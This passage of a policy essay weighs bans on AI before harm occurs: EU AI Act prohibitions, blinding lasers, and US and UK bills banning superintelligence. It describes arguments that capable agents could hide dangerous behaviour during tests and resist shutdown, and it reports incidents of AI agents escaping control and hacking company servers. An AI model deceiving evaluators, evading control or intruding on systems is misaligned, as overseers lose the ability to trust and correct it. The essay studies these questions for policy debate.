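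The evidence on live biometric identification combines predicted harm with documented cases. These systems compare people's faces with a watchlist as they walk past. The European Commission predicted a "chilling effect on democracy", meaning that people who expect to be identified may stay away from protests, but cited no measurement of it. It did cite rulings against actual deployments. Regulators had stopped facial recognition in Swedish and French schools, and in 2020 the English Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police. Lawmakers relied on similar predictions in recital 32, which describes a feeling of constant surveillance and errors that fall more heavily on some groups.

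### Wrongs that injure nobody

The South Wales case shows that someone can be wronged without being injured. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained that police cameras had scanned his face in Cardiff, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. The police did not stop him, and their software deleted the data of anyone who did not match the watchlist. The court still found a breach of his right to private life, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

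The philosopher Arthur Ripstein gave a purer example in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006). A stranger lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed, damages nothing and leaves no trace. You are no worse off, yet he has wronged you, because you have the right to decide who uses your house. On this view, an employer who reads workers' emotions without a good reason wrongs them, whatever happens to them afterwards.

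The rights-based argument, like precaution, allows a ban before anyone has been hurt, but the two respond differently to reassuring evidence. Suppose a ten-year study of emotion recognition in offices found no unfair dismissals, discrimination or stress. A precautionary ban would lose its basis, because the predicted harm had not occurred. Someone who supported the ban because they think the practice is degrading would not have to change their mind.

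If no finding can count against the argument, people who do not share its moral judgement cannot test it, and a legislature could call anything it disliked inherently wrong. The EU limits this danger by tying such claims to its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which courts interpret. But a court can find that a practice violated rights without finding that the practice is always wrong. The judges in Bridges's case objected to inadequate rules, and better rules might resolve that objection. To justify a ban, its supporters must also show that no safeguards would be enough.

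Lawmakers did not go that far on live identification. The Act lets member states authorise police to use it to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent attacks and other imminent threats to life, and to locate suspects in serious cases. The European Commission justifies these exceptions by weighing consequences, arguing that the public interest in these narrowly defined situations outweighs the risks to rights. Many rights can give way to a strong enough reason, so the exceptions do not refute the claim that the practice is wrong, but they make evidence about its benefits and dangers relevant.

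### Two arguments from the same campaigners

Rights groups used both kinds of argument while the Act was being drafted. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, was one of more than 60 organisations that sent the Commission an open letter in January 2021 calling for "red lines". They wanted bans on social scoring, predictive policing, risk assessments in criminal law, and some uses of AI in welfare and border control. EDRi had already published a collection of case studies, *Impermissible AI and fundamental rights breaches*, whose title combines a moral judgement with a reference to a record of breaches.

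The European Commission rejected several of these requests, including the one on predictive policing, because it thought transparency, accuracy and human oversight could make such systems acceptable and even beneficial. EDRi kept pressing for stronger prohibitions in its *Submission to European Commission adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The final Act bans predictive policing based solely on a person's profile or personality.

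The EU's data-protection authorities combined the arguments more closely in their Joint Opinion 5/2021 of June 2021. They supported the ban on social scoring partly on a prediction, that scoring can lead to discrimination, and partly on principle, that it conflicts with the EU's fundamental values. They wanted to ban all automated recognition of people's features in public places, whoever used it, because they expected it to destroy anonymity irreversibly and discourage people from assembling and speaking freely. They also thought that having a computer classify people by their future behaviour, regardless of their free will, was an affront to human dignity.

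Arguing from both dignity and predicted discrimination is sensible. A legislator who is unmoved by appeals to dignity may still worry about discrimination, and if the predicted discrimination proves hard to measure, the appeal to dignity remains. But using both arguments makes it harder to know what would change the campaigners' minds, so anyone who demands a ban on both grounds should say whether they would still support it if one of them failed.

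### How a practice joins the list

Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to assess each year whether the list of bans needs amending. Within limits, the Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses by itself, but only new legislation can change the bans. The first review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), is dated 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force.

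The Act does not specify what evidence a new ban needs, so the Commission inferred a test from the law's purpose. It looks for "substantial evidence" that the present list fails to deal with an especially harmful and abusive practice, and sets at least two conditions:

- A new or emerging practice undermines EU values or Charter rights, and the list does not cover it.
- Other EU laws leave a gap that makes a review of the bans necessary.

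Neither condition mentions victims, but in practice the Commission gave recorded harm considerable weight. It searched the OECD's incident monitor, which listed 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. It took these incidents into account when it rejected proposals to ban AI in migration management, voice clones in consumer products and AI-generated personas in political messaging. It acknowledged the entries were brief, incomplete and often unverified.

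Most member states consulted saw no need for a change, mainly because the bans were new and authorities had no experience of enforcing them. The Commission also received 547 responses to a public consultation, just over 10% of which proposed new bans. It reported that a significant number of respondents considered the list sufficient, but it included those who had left the question blank.

Several respondents wanted to extend the ban on emotion recognition to sensitive settings such as migration, where the Act merely classifies it as high-risk. The Commission saw no immediate need, citing a "lack of empirical evidence" that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights. But those rules did not yet apply, so nobody could have collected evidence of how well they worked. The original ban on emotion recognition at work never had to meet that standard. The Commission's position is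 defensible as a decision to try the milder rules first, but it doesn't show that those rules work.

The first additions to the list came through a separate bill. The European Parliament approved that bill, which included the nudification ban, less than four weeks after the date of the review. The incident search had stopped seven months before the Grok surge. An annual review that relies on incident reports can therefore miss a sudden wave of abuse as well as a harm that has not happened yet.

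### The ban on blinding lasers

Long before the AI Act, governments banned blinding laser weapons before they had any victims. In October 1995, states meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The protocol forbids states to use laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had campaigned for the ban, described it as the first since 1868 to outlaw a militarily useful weapon before its use on the battlefield.

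Delegates had no cases of soldiers blinded by laser weapons to consider, but they knew a good deal about the injury. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC had brought together eye doctors, psychologists, laser specialists and military experts, and it published their findings as *Blinding Weapons* (1993). Accidents and animal experiments had shown that a laser beam too weak to burn skin can destroy sight, because the eye focuses it onto the retina, and that surgeons cannot repair the damage. Delegates also had reason to expect that soldiers would be blinded, because the United States was developing laser weapons that could do it and a Chinese company was advertising one for export.

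The main argument against banning blinding lasers was that it is better to be blinded than killed. Supporters of the ban answered that armies would use lasers in addition to guns, so the blinded would be extra casualties. They also appealed to an old rule of war against unnecessary suffering, and many delegates found deliberate blinding abhorrent. The case for the ban combined a well-founded forecast of injury with a judgement that deliberate blinding was wrong in itself.

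Military interests mattered too. Armies had other ways to disable an enemy and reason to fear these cheap, portable weapons in the hands of others. The United States dropped its opposition only weeks before the protocol was adopted. The protocol is also narrow. It does not forbid states to develop or manufacture the weapons, and it leaves rangefinders and lasers aimed at equipment lawful, even if they sometimes blind people by accident. In the terms used for AI, it is much closer to a use ban than a capability ban.

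The same conference failed to agree on tighter rules for landmines, which the ICRC estimated were killing or maiming about 2,000 people a month. States accepted a ban on a weapon with no battlefield victims, but tens of thousands of landmine victims were not enough to bring agreement, largely because many armies relied on mines.

### Autonomous weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, have tried to repeat this success under the same convention. Human Rights Watch made the comparison explicitly in *Precedent for Preemption* (2015). Like EDRi, these campaigners make two kinds of argument: they predict that machines will mistake civilians for soldiers and that nobody will be held responsible, and they say that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity even if it chooses the right target.

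The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2015 that the ban on blinding lasers was a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons, partly because armies could easily do without the lasers. Later events have largely supported this view. Autonomy is useful for many military tasks, and it comes in degrees, so negotiators cannot define what is banned as easily as they could for a laser built to blind. The predicted harm is also less certain. Everyone agreed on what a laser does to a retina, whereas supporters of autonomous weapons claim that they could eventually make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers. If that proved true, the prediction about civilians would be wrong and the campaign for a ban would depend on the argument from dignity.

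It may already be too late to ban autonomous weapons before anyone uses them. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had targeted retreating fighters with drones capable of attacking autonomously, though it did not establish that a drone had killed anyone without human control.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision advances the campaign but falls far short of the 1995 protocol. More evidence of harm might help, but the landmine talks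 suggest it would not be enough while major powers want the weapons.

### A strict rule applied to the AI Act

The table applies a hypothetical rule to the eight practices the EU originally banned. Under this rule, the EU could ban only practices with a recorded European victim, and a rights violation would count as harm even where nobody lost money, health or liberty. The table uses cases cited in the Commission's documents, the Hungarian fine, and fines against Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from pictures on the internet. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022.

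| Banned practice | Strongest recorded case | Would the ban survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | None cited | No |
| Exploiting vulnerable people | None cited, though in one experiment robots swayed children's answers | No |
| Social scoring | Dutch families pursued over childcare benefit | Yes, for welfare |
| Predicting crime from a profile | A discontinued Dutch tool that rated children's risk of offending | Doubtful |
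| Indiscriminate collection of faces | Fines against Clearview AI | Yes |
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | Hungarian fine, mainly about customers | Doubtful |
| Sorting people by sensitive traits | None cited | No |
| Live biometric identification by police | Ed Bridges in Cardiff | Yes |

Three of the eight bans would clearly remain, and the one on social scoring would become narrower. If the rule also required an injury beyond the rights violation itself, the Dutch families' case is the only one here that would clearly qualify, though better records might show that some of the others do too.

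Rights campaigners who fought for this list therefore cannot consistently reject a ban on superintelligence merely because there are no victims. They can still object that the case for it is weaker. The laser protocol was based on a known injury and an existing weapon, and the AI Act's bans mostly cover things software can already do to people. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, and calling the predicted danger a rights violation does not make the prediction more reliable.

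## Why do catastrophic-risk advocates want a ban before any victims?

Rights campaigners can say that a superintelligence ban rests on weaker evidence than the AI Act's bans do. Many catastrophic-risk advocates would agree that the evidence is incomplete, but they argue that governments cannot safely wait for more, because nobody could learn from a final disaster, tests may not expose a dangerous system, and people may be unable to withdraw a capability once it exists. These arguments concern what to do if catastrophe is a serious possibility, not how likely it is.

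### No second attempt

People usually make a technology safe by trial and error. An aircraft crashes, investigators find the fault, and regulators make the manufacturer fix it on every aircraft of that type. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this method fails for any disaster that would wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential:

1. Trial and error protects people only if someone survives the failure, learns its cause and can act on the lesson.
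2. After human extinction, or a permanent loss of control, nobody could do that.
3. People must therefore have protection against such a disaster in place before it happens for the first time.

The ruin argument of Taleb and colleagues depends on repeated exposure, but Bostrom's applies even to a danger that people face only once.

The argument that a ban must come first because nobody could change the rules afterwards applies only to disasters that are final. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Either would be terrible, but most people would survive and could change the rules afterwards. Anyone who wants a ban because of disasters on that scale needs a different argument, such as that the disaster would do more harm than the ban.

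Bostrom's argument also assumes that a final disaster could arrive without smaller ones first. Critics can object that complicated technologies usually fail in minor ways before they fail badly, and that engineers could learn from the malfunctions of the many weaker systems developers would build on the way to a superintelligence. Advocates answer, plausibly, that lessons from a system people can switch off may not apply to one they can't, though this is also a prediction.

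Someone can accept the whole argument without supporting a ban, because it calls for foresight, which can take other forms. In the same paper, Bostrom doubted that governments could make a ban on a commercially valuable technology fully effective. He preferred "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

### Tests that a dangerous system could pass

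If people cannot learn from the disaster, they might hope to learn from tests. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in Science in April 2024, that some systems defeat this hope. They were writing about "long-term planning agents". Developers train these by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour so that it becomes more common, and they train them to pursue results over long periods. The argument goes as follows:

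1. Training shapes such an agent to obtain as much reward as possible. If the agent is capable enough, the surest way to do so may be to take control of the source of the reward and stop people from interfering.
2. A safety test either gives the agent a real opportunity to escape human control or it does not.
3. If it does, the test is itself dangerous.
4. If it does not, the agent may detect this and behave well until a real opportunity arises, so a good result proves little.
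5. No test of a sufficiently capable agent is therefore both safe and informative, and governments should not let developers build one.

Laboratory emissions tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars were misleading because the cars' software recognised the test conditions and fully controlled pollution only then. Researchers exposed the difference safely by measuring exhaust fumes on ordinary roads, but the equivalent test of a dangerous AI agent would involve releasing it.

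Cohen and his co-authors expect deception to emerge from training, whereas Volkswagen's engineers programmed it deliberately. The paper's argument therefore depends on the premises that the agent can tell a test from real use and that it will behave differently as a result. Bengio and colleagues found that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from deployment. This supports the first premise, but it does not establish that a model which notices a test will hide dangerous behaviour.

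The best objection is that behaviour in a test is only one kind of evidence. Researchers can also examine a model's internal computations, or study how behaviour changes from weaker models to stronger ones. These methods are still imperfect, but if they improve, developers might be able to show that an agent is safe without giving it a chance to escape. Another objection is that no test result can ever count in the developer's favour if bad behaviour is a sign of danger and good behaviour is a possible sign of concealment.

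Cohen and his co-authors reduce this difficulty by limiting their argument to one class of very capable agents and leaving other systems to ordinary testing. Regulators would still have to decide which systems belong to that class, which is harder than it was in 2024 because developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models for long tasks.

### Capabilities that people cannot withdraw

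A use ban works by identifying and punishing users, which may come too late for some capabilities. A trained model is a computer file, and after someone publishes or steals it, others can easily copy it and no authority can find every copy. Banning a dangerous use at that point will deter people who fear punishment, but it will have little effect on a determined criminal or a foreign army. A sufficiently capable system might also copy itself to other computers or obstruct attempts to shut it down. If any of this can happen before a government reacts, only a rule that prevents the capability from existing will work.

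People copy open-weight AI models every day, but the other half of this argument, lasting resistance by the system itself, is still a prediction.

The argument that models are easy to copy supports a narrower rule than a capability ban. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can still turn it off, so a government could forbid companies to release model files and require strong protection against theft. A more serious objection is that easy copying also weakens the case for a national ban. If methods spread as readily as files, a country that bans a capability gains only the time others need to catch up, perhaps the few months that Narayanan and Kapoor estimate.

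Advocates can reply that a government can police the building of leading models more easily than the copying of them, because building one still takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, while copying one takes only an internet connection and some storage. This is a good reply as long as training remains expensive.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that equals human ability across most tasks. Some proposals to ban it define the banned system as whatever could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that this definition is useless in court, because the law has to apply before the outcome occurs. The essay recommends "crisp thresholds" for dangerous precursors, modeled on nuclear treaties, and strict liability, under which prosecutors need not prove what the developer intended.

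### What the advocates ask for

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly with more than 200 prominent supporters, asked governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. It suggested limits on uses, such as giving AI command of nuclear weapons, and on capabilities, such as systems copying themselves without authorisation. It based its case both on forecasts and on deceptive behaviour that some advanced systems had already shown. Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026.

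A month later the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported that 50,000 people had signed it. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a separate bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, names the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among those behind the demand. It quotes the statement's condition that the prohibition stay in place until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

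The prohibition could be lifted only with scientific consensus that the system is safe and with public buy-in. Requiring public buy-in would let people refuse even a safe superintelligence, perhaps because they do not want machines to do most of the world's work. Requiring consensus conflicts with the argument from testing. If no test of a very capable agent can be both safe and informative, scientists would have to reach consensus through theory or by inspecting the system's internal workings. Bengio, who supports both the statement and the argument, would presumably accept this requirement. It makes the prohibition much harder to lift than its wording suggests.

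Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), "Instead of waiting for another warning shot, governments need to act now". The word "another" implies that there have already been warning shots, so Miotti treats existing incidents as sufficient warning. This is a stronger claim than saying that governments should act without any evidence from experience.

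Some people who fear the same catastrophe do not want a ban. In an essay described in Axios' *First look* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would keep "scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence" while outside groups checked their work. The plan is consistent with Bostrom's warning about final disasters, but it assumes that more time would let people learn enough along the way.

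### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) is the most detailed attempt to turn these arguments into law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence.

The sponsors changed the bill's definition of the systems it covers between announcing it on 3 September 2026 and introducing it on 23 September. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from the day of the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill as introduced covers a system that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail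 violators*.

Dropping "match" narrowed the wording considerably. OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the original wording would have outlawed a product that went on sale the same day. But "most" is still a lower bar than the "nearly all" in the usual meaning of superintelligence. It also matters which humans the system is compared with, because it can outperform an average adult in most domains long before it outperforms the best specialist in each.

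The bill's other test is whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity. The essay on outcomes criticises this kind of definition, because the only conclusive proof would be that the system had already done so. Prosecutors would have to rely on experts' opinions of what it could do.

The bill covers much more than superintelligence. It sets rules for three groups of systems, which can overlap:

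| Systems | What puts a system in the group | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | It exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Nobody may develop or deploy it |
| Systems with a "precursor" trait | It displays at least one of six listed traits | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy it |
| Advanced AI | Its training took 10²⁵ operations or more | Development stops until a new department is fully staffed and has set rules; after that, companies need a charter |

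The threshold for advanced AI counts the arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. For a language model, engineers estimate the total from the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in the model, and the number of tokens, which are the words and pieces of words in its training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. Quadrupling the parameters to 400 billion gives 3.6 × 10²⁵, well over the limit. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was about that size, and anyone could download it in 2024. The pause would therefore stop work on systems far short of superintelligence. However, Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the head of the new Department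 of Artificial Intelligence could adjust the limit as the technology advances.

The pause would last until officials had staffed a department and written rules, neither of which requires any discovery about safety. The permanent ban on superintelligence would stay in force even if scientists learned how to control it, so it is stricter than the statement that Sanders quoted in the other bill.

Once the department was running, companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one to the public, according to Roll Call. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department. Wilkins adds that companies would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. Some opponents of the ban support this part. Marcus, for example, told the Senate in 2023 that the country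 needed an AI agency.

The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the "destruction of artificial superintelligence", according to the sponsors' summary. But the fear behind the bill is that a superintelligence could resist being shut down, and officials could not supervise the destruction of a system that did. If they could, the case for banning it in advance would be weaker. The power makes most sense for a system that inspectors discover early, while its developers still control it.

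Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution or loss of the right to do business. Wilkins also reports ten-year bans on working in the industry. The sponsors compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But a nuclear weapon is easier to recognise than a system that meets the bill's definition, and people who risk 20 years in prison need to know in advance what is illegal.

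### The sponsors' appeal to the record

The Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence is meant to prevent a harm that has not happened, but its sponsors also point to incidents that have. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites recent cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) opens with messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another during such an incident.

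When an AI system breaks into a company's computers, the company suffers a documented harm, though one far smaller than the harm the bill is meant to prevent. The sponsors cite these incidents mainly as signs of worse to come. The incidents are more direct evidence of today's hacking and poor supervision than of the risk of human extinction.

The sponsors also appeal to the companies' own promises. According to the announcement, Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems outgrew the companies' ability to operate them safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. A company that has promised to stop in some circumstances cannot easily call the idea of stopping absurd. But the companies promised to stop only if safeguards failed, and the ban on superintelligence would apply even if the safeguards worked.

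Some AI company employees also support the bill. Fortune quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, who backs it because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Cerón Uribe doesn't consider a large possible benefit enough reason to take the risk, which is close to the reasoning behind Gardiner's rule.

### Would the bill outlaw today's AI?

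The most specific objection to the bill concerns its clause on precursors. In the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, Del Schlangen quotes the bill's definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call names three more: a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors mentioned on 3 September.

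Schlangen's argument relies on the sponsors' statement, made when they introduced the bill, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list, and either one is enough for a system to be banned. By the sponsors' description, then, the bill would outlaw leading systems that companies already sell.

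Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. One could dispute whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the clause also covers automation, and "greatly" does not apply to that.

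Schlangen's objection is sound as a reading of the bill's wording, and it could go further. Poker programs have bluffed human players for years, and bluffing is deception, so a court that read the bill literally might classify a poker program as a precursor to superintelligence. The bill also punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and a developer whose last model was good at hacking could hardly claim to be surprised that the next one was too.

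There is still a case for keeping the clause. If the arguments for acting first are correct, a ban that applied only to a finished superintelligence would come too late, so it has to cover some earlier stage. Automated AI research is a reasonable choice because it could shorten the time between a system that people can control and one that they cannot. But the bill names traits without saying how much of each is too much. A law could instead forbid a system that carries out a complete research project without human direction, or one that breaks into a set of well-defended test computers. Courts could apply such limits more easily, but developers could also more easily stay just below them.

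Neither sponsor appears to have answered the objection directly. Casar said at the bill's introduction that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, but he did not say there what would happen to models that have a listed trait. A company might be able to keep its model after removing the trait, since the department would have the power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Removal may be impractical, however, because the skill that lets a model find a flaw in a program also helps it repair one.

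Casar has since said, in an interview released on 11 November, that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, should be a priority for the new Congress. Schlangen notes that the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A bill on this subject alone could leave out the traits that ordinary software also has, but Congress would still have to decide how much automation to allow.

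### Lost benefits and foreign rivals

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected to the bill on the day it was announced, before the text was public. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued in a statement that AI's benefits are "already tangible, while many of the most dire risks remain speculative" (ITIF, 2026). Castro wants safety research and testing to proceed alongside the development of more capable systems.

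Castro is right about the difference in evidence, but the tangible benefits come from existing systems. A ban limited to superintelligence would give up the benefits of future systems, which are predictions just as the harms are. His objection is stronger against the precursor clause, which could take away tools that people already use. His preference for testing during development also assumes that tests will reveal the danger, which Cohen and his co-authors deny for the most capable agents.

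ITIF also argues that China would not stop even if the United States did, so the ban would give Beijing an advantage and leave the underlying risks in place. The sponsors expected this objection, and their bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. But the American ban would not wait for an agreement, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without one. A unilateral ban is easier to defend if the leading American companies are the most likely to build a dangerous system soon, because stopping them would gain time, but harder if a less careful rival is only months behind.

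Some people who share the bill's aims also worry about its breadth. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

The writer Cal Newport rejects the bill's premise but accepts the complaint about the companies. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale, but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he blames recent harms on "reckless experiments" and thinks companies could avoid them by following common-sense safety protocols and concentrating on useful products. If he is right, the incidents that the sponsors cite support rules on how laboratories conduct experiments, but not a limit on what they may eventually build. Advocates of a ban would answer that good conduct is not enough if a system can defeat the precautions. The dispute is partly about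 whether the precautions were poor or the systems were hard to contain, and investigating each incident could help settle that.

The bill's prospects improved when Democrats won control of Congress in November. Wilkins says it is gaining support but doubts whether moderate Democrats will back it. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January, when the new Congress begins. President Trump, who could veto it, has opposed what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

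### The British bill

Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links the American proposal with a UK bill that would also ban superintelligent AI. The UK bill's supporters put more weight on national security. In a speech for the bill, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the speaker compared a superintelligence developed in Britain to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one’s command". The speaker warned that it could seize critical infrastructure and run influence operations, and argued that Britain could not be truly sovereign if it allowed such a system.

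Comparing a superintelligence to an armed force that answers to nobody explains why someone might want a ban without expecting human extinction. A government does not normally let such a force set up on its territory and then wait to see whether it attacks. But an armed force has visible soldiers and weapons, whereas people dispute whether a superintelligence would act like one.

A national law can protect British sovereignty only in part. A British ban could stop companies from building a superintelligence in Britain, but a system built in California or China could reach British infrastructure over the internet. ControlAI, which supports the bill, says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. Most of the protection the bill's supporters want depends on those efforts succeeding in the countries where the leading companies are based.

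## What counts as evidence of a harm that has not happened?

The American and British bills are aimed at a system that nobody has built, so their supporters rely on theoretical arguments, tests of what existing models can do, incidents that stopped short of disaster, and forecasts.

There is much more evidence for some risks than for others. When the first International AI Safety Report came out in 2025, AI was already causing harm through scams, intimate images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, unreliable answers, bias and breaches of privacy. There was only partial evidence for large-scale effects on jobs, hacking and biological attacks that use AI, and loss of control, and experts' predictions about these risks differed widely. Hacking clearly became a documented harm in July 2026, when AI agents broke into a company's servers without anyone telling them to. An irreversible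 loss of control, which the bills' supporters fear most, remains a prediction.

Standards of evidence also vary between fields. Health officials usually expect trials or observational data, but economic policymakers routinely act on models and forecasts. Critics of a ban who see "no evidence" that superintelligence would be dangerous are often applying something like the medical standard, while advocates who see plenty of evidence are closer to the economic one.

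### Theoretical argument

A theoretical argument starts from premises about how a system is built and works out what the system would do. Michael Cohen and his co-authors used this kind of argument to conclude that a very capable planning agent's good behaviour in a test proves little. The main advantage of such arguments is that people can make them before the system exists.

However, a valid argument establishes only that the conclusion follows from the premises. If an argument needs five independent premises, and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is

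0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. A sceptic can abuse this arithmetic by dividing an argument into more and more steps, and it leaves out other routes to the same disaster. But it explains how someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

Theory can provide strong evidence of a catastrophe that nobody has seen. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy world agriculture.

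Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no theory comparable to the physics of a falling rock, because the unknowns concern technological progress and governance, which are much harder to model. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs as much as the brain. Even if that assumption were right, it would not show whether people could control the AI.

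Catastrophic-risk advocates accept theoretical argument as grounds for a ban when the disaster would be irreversible, because they do not expect better evidence to arrive in time. The judges in *Pfizer* would also have wanted scientific data. Rights campaigners also argue without data when they call social scoring incompatible with human dignity. But their claim is a moral judgement about a practice anyone can describe, and it does not depend on predicting how an unfamiliar machine would behave.

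### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, so that people can find dangerous abilities before anyone uses them. ExploitGym, which researchers at four institutions published in May 2026, uses 898 tasks to measure whether an AI agent can turn a reported flaw in real software into a working attack. Willison (2026) quotes the results in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 157 tasks (17%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 at 54 (6%). Every other combination of model and software solved fewer than 15 tasks.

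These scores are good evidence of an ability, and the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 suggests that the ability can grow quickly. They are weaker evidence of harm, because the damage an attacker could do depends on how fast defenders repair the flaws and on the *marginal risk*, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with search engines and ordinary hacking tools. The scores also do not measure whether a model would attack anyone without instructions.

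A test result also depends on the setup around the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an evaluation the company created after the July break-in to measure how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when researchers added ChatGPT's instructions and software. Both results would be correct, but they describe different systems, so a regulator might cite the result for the model alone as grounds for a ban while the company cites the result with ChatGPT's setup to defend its product.

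Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because the testers gave it too little time or poor tools, or because it recognised the test and held back. A test also stops being useful for comparing models once they all pass it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models' AI research abilities were also getting harder to measure. A law that defined forbidden systems by their test scores would therefore need new tests frequently.

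Outside testers often depend on the developer for their evidence. METR, the non-profit whose estimate Schlangen cited against the Sanders–Casar bill, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research before Anthropic released the model. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR was unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary of the assessment before it appeared in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks.

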